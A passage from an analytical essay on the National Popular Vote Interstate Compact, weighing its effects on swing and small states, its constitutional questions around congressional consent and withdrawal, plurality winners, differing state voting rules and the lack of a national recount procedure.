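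A national popular vote would remove both the small states' extra electoral weight and the advantage that winner-take-all gives to closely divided states. Kikuchi and Koriyama's payoff formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of the weights alone if states' margins are assumed to be independent and equally spread. Under those assumptions, states with fewer than about 570,000 people per electoral vote would do worse under a national popular vote than under winner-take-all. Nevada, with 517,000, would lose about a tenth of its payoff. The other four states would gain, Pennsylvania by nearly a fifth. But all five usually have close elections, and losing the advantage of closeness could outweigh these gains. If Pennsylvania's margins are typically half as wide as those elsewhere, it would lose about 40 percent of its payoff.

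Shapiro disagrees. At an event that Rahmanan (2026) describes in *America's swing states face a King Lear dilemma*, he said Pennsylvania "can still play a massive role even in a national popular vote." It would still matter because it has about 4 percent of the country's people, but it would no longer be the most courted state, as it was in 2024.

By the same calculation, Vermont, Hawaii, Delaware, Rhode Island, Maine and New Mexico would all lose payoff, yet all six joined, so concern for state influence can't have been decisive there. In a 2017 study that de Mouzon and colleagues cite, Sheahan Virgin found that the compact advances furthest where Democrats control lawmaking. This pattern was no weaker in overrepresented states, but it was so much weaker in swing states that even Democrats there were unlikely to help the compact advance.

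It has also become less clear which party the compact would help. The Electoral College gave Republicans an advantage of nearly four points in 2020 but only 0.2 points in 2024. Democrats who expect another large Republican advantage have a reason to act before 2028, but the recent figures don't guarantee that advantage.

### The consent of Congress

Article I, Section 10 of the Constitution bars states from entering "any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, argues that the popular vote compact would therefore be unconstitutional without congressional approval.

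Supporters reply that the Supreme Court has never required congressional consent for every agreement between states. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), it said the clause was aimed at agreements that increase the states' political power at the expense of federal supremacy. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), it upheld a tax compact that Congress had not approved. Supporters argue that because states already have the power to decide how to appoint their electors, using that power together takes nothing from the federal government.

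The precedents help the compact's supporters, but the compact goes further than a tax agreement. Except in a national tie, it would guarantee one candidate at least 270 electoral votes, leaving the House of Representatives almost no chance to choose a president. It would also make the electors of nonmember states irrelevant to the outcome. Supporters can answer that votes from those states would still count equally in the national total. No court has ruled on the compact, so it is unclear whether that answer is enough.

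Congress could remove the doubt by consenting to the compact, but consent normally takes the form of legislation, which Trump could veto until January 2029. The courts may refuse to hear a challenge until the compact is in force, so a ruling could come in the middle of the 2028 campaign.

Opponents' second constitutional argument concerns the framers' intent, which the America First Policy Institute's *Bill Analysis* says the compact seriously violates. This argument is weaker because the framers left the method of appointing electors to state legislatures, as *McPherson v. Blacker* confirmed. However, the case did not decide whether a state may appoint electors based on votes cast elsewhere.

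### Leaving after the votes are in

If about 60,000 Ohio voters had switched sides in 2004, John Kerry would have become president even though George W. Bush led by three million votes nationally. Under the compact, California and New York would then have had to appoint Bush's electors, defeating the candidate their own voters preferred. Miller, whom de Mouzon and colleagues quote, expects states to be most tempted to defect when the compact changes the winner, as it would have here.

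The compact bans states from withdrawing between July 20 and the inauguration. National Popular Vote argues that this ban is enforceable because an interstate compact is a contract, and the Constitution forbids states from impairing the obligation of a contract. Federal law also requires states to appoint electors under laws they passed before Election Day.

Those are good reasons to think that a late withdrawal would fail in court. But *McPherson* quoted with approval a Senate report saying that a legislature can always resume its power over electors, and a defecting state would cite that passage. The judges would have only a few weeks to rule.

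### Federalism and small states

In April 2025, Sean Parnell of Save Our States Action, a group that defends the Electoral College, urged Maine's legislature to withdraw the state from the compact. In *Testimony of Sean Parnell*, he objected that Maine would appoint its electors according to the national result instead of its own. Maine remained a member.

Supporters answer that the compact would count votes nationally without taking away anyone's vote. A Republican's vote in Maine's first district now adds nothing to the Republican electoral total, but under the compact it would count the same as any other vote in the country. States would also keep running their own elections.

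This doesn't fully answer the objection, since someone may believe that states as such should choose the president. Small states would also lose influence. In the calculation above, Wyoming's payoff falls by two thirds, from 0.0113 to about 0.0038. The earlier finding that every state gains from the proportional rule was based on states keeping their present electoral votes, so it doesn't extend to a national popular vote. Candidates rarely compete for Wyoming now, so its voters might not notice the difference.

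### Winners without a majority

The compact would elect the candidate with the most votes nationwide, even without a majority. Darin DeWitt and Thomas Schwartz object that its supporters speak of majorities but have written a plurality rule. The economists Eric Maskin and Amartya Sen call the compact the most promising reform available, but they also consider plurality elections highly unsatisfactory.

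The present system can also elect a president without a popular majority. Bill Clinton won in 1992 with 43 percent of the vote, and Abraham Lincoln in 1860 with less than 40. The system requires a majority of electors, and the House chooses the president if no candidate has one. Under the compact, a candidate with 35 percent of the vote could win a four-way race outright, but winner-take-all can also turn that share into an electoral majority.

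Maskin and Sen suggest rewriting the compact so that member states support a candidate whom a majority of voters prefers to each rival. Officials would need voters' rankings from the whole country to identify that candidate, but the compact can't make nonmember states collect them.

### Fifty-one sets of voting rules

States differ in who may vote, what identification voters need and when mailed ballots must arrive. A state's electoral weight doesn't now depend on how many people vote, so these differences directly affect only its own result. In a national count, a state could increase its share of the total vote by making voting easier or lowering the voting age.

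Supporters see this as an improvement, because states that kept citizens from voting would lose influence, whereas the southern states kept theirs after the Civil War. The effects would usually be small. If California's turnout had been 5 percent higher in 2024 and the new voters had split like the rest of the state, Harris's lead there would have grown by about 160,000 votes, or 0.1 percent of all votes cast nationally. A change of that size could decide only an extremely close election, though the unequal treatment would exist in every election.

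Adding up the national vote also raises problems. Miller points out that no official body now declares a national popular-vote winner, and that nonmember states aren't obliged to hold a popular vote. The compact counts votes only from states that hold one, and federal law requires governors to certify the number of votes for each slate of electors. Some totals could still be ambiguous. Alabama's 1960 ballots could be counted in several ways that gave different national totals, and Maine and Alaska now let voters rank presidential candidates. The compact does not specify whether a state with ranked ballots should report first choices or the totals after eliminating the weaker candidates. Member states could settle that before an election by agreeing on one method.

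### A national recount

Pete du Pont, a former governor of Delaware, warned that a national count would encourage fraud. He argued that Al Gore's lead in 2000 came to only 3.1 votes for each of the country's 175,000 precincts, and that finding three votes in a precinct isn't difficult. But overturning that lead would have required finding that many votes in every precinct, or many more in some of them. Bush's lead in Florida, which decided the election, was only about a thousandth as large.

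Recounts would be needed less often under the compact, because one large count is less likely than 51 smaller ones to produce a margin small enough for counting errors to matter. But the compact would handle a national result that close badly, because it has no procedure for a national recount. Each state would follow its own law, which may not allow a recount where one candidate won easily, even though votes there would matter as much as any others. Officials would have 36 days to finish. Congress has the power to set up a national procedure but has not done so.
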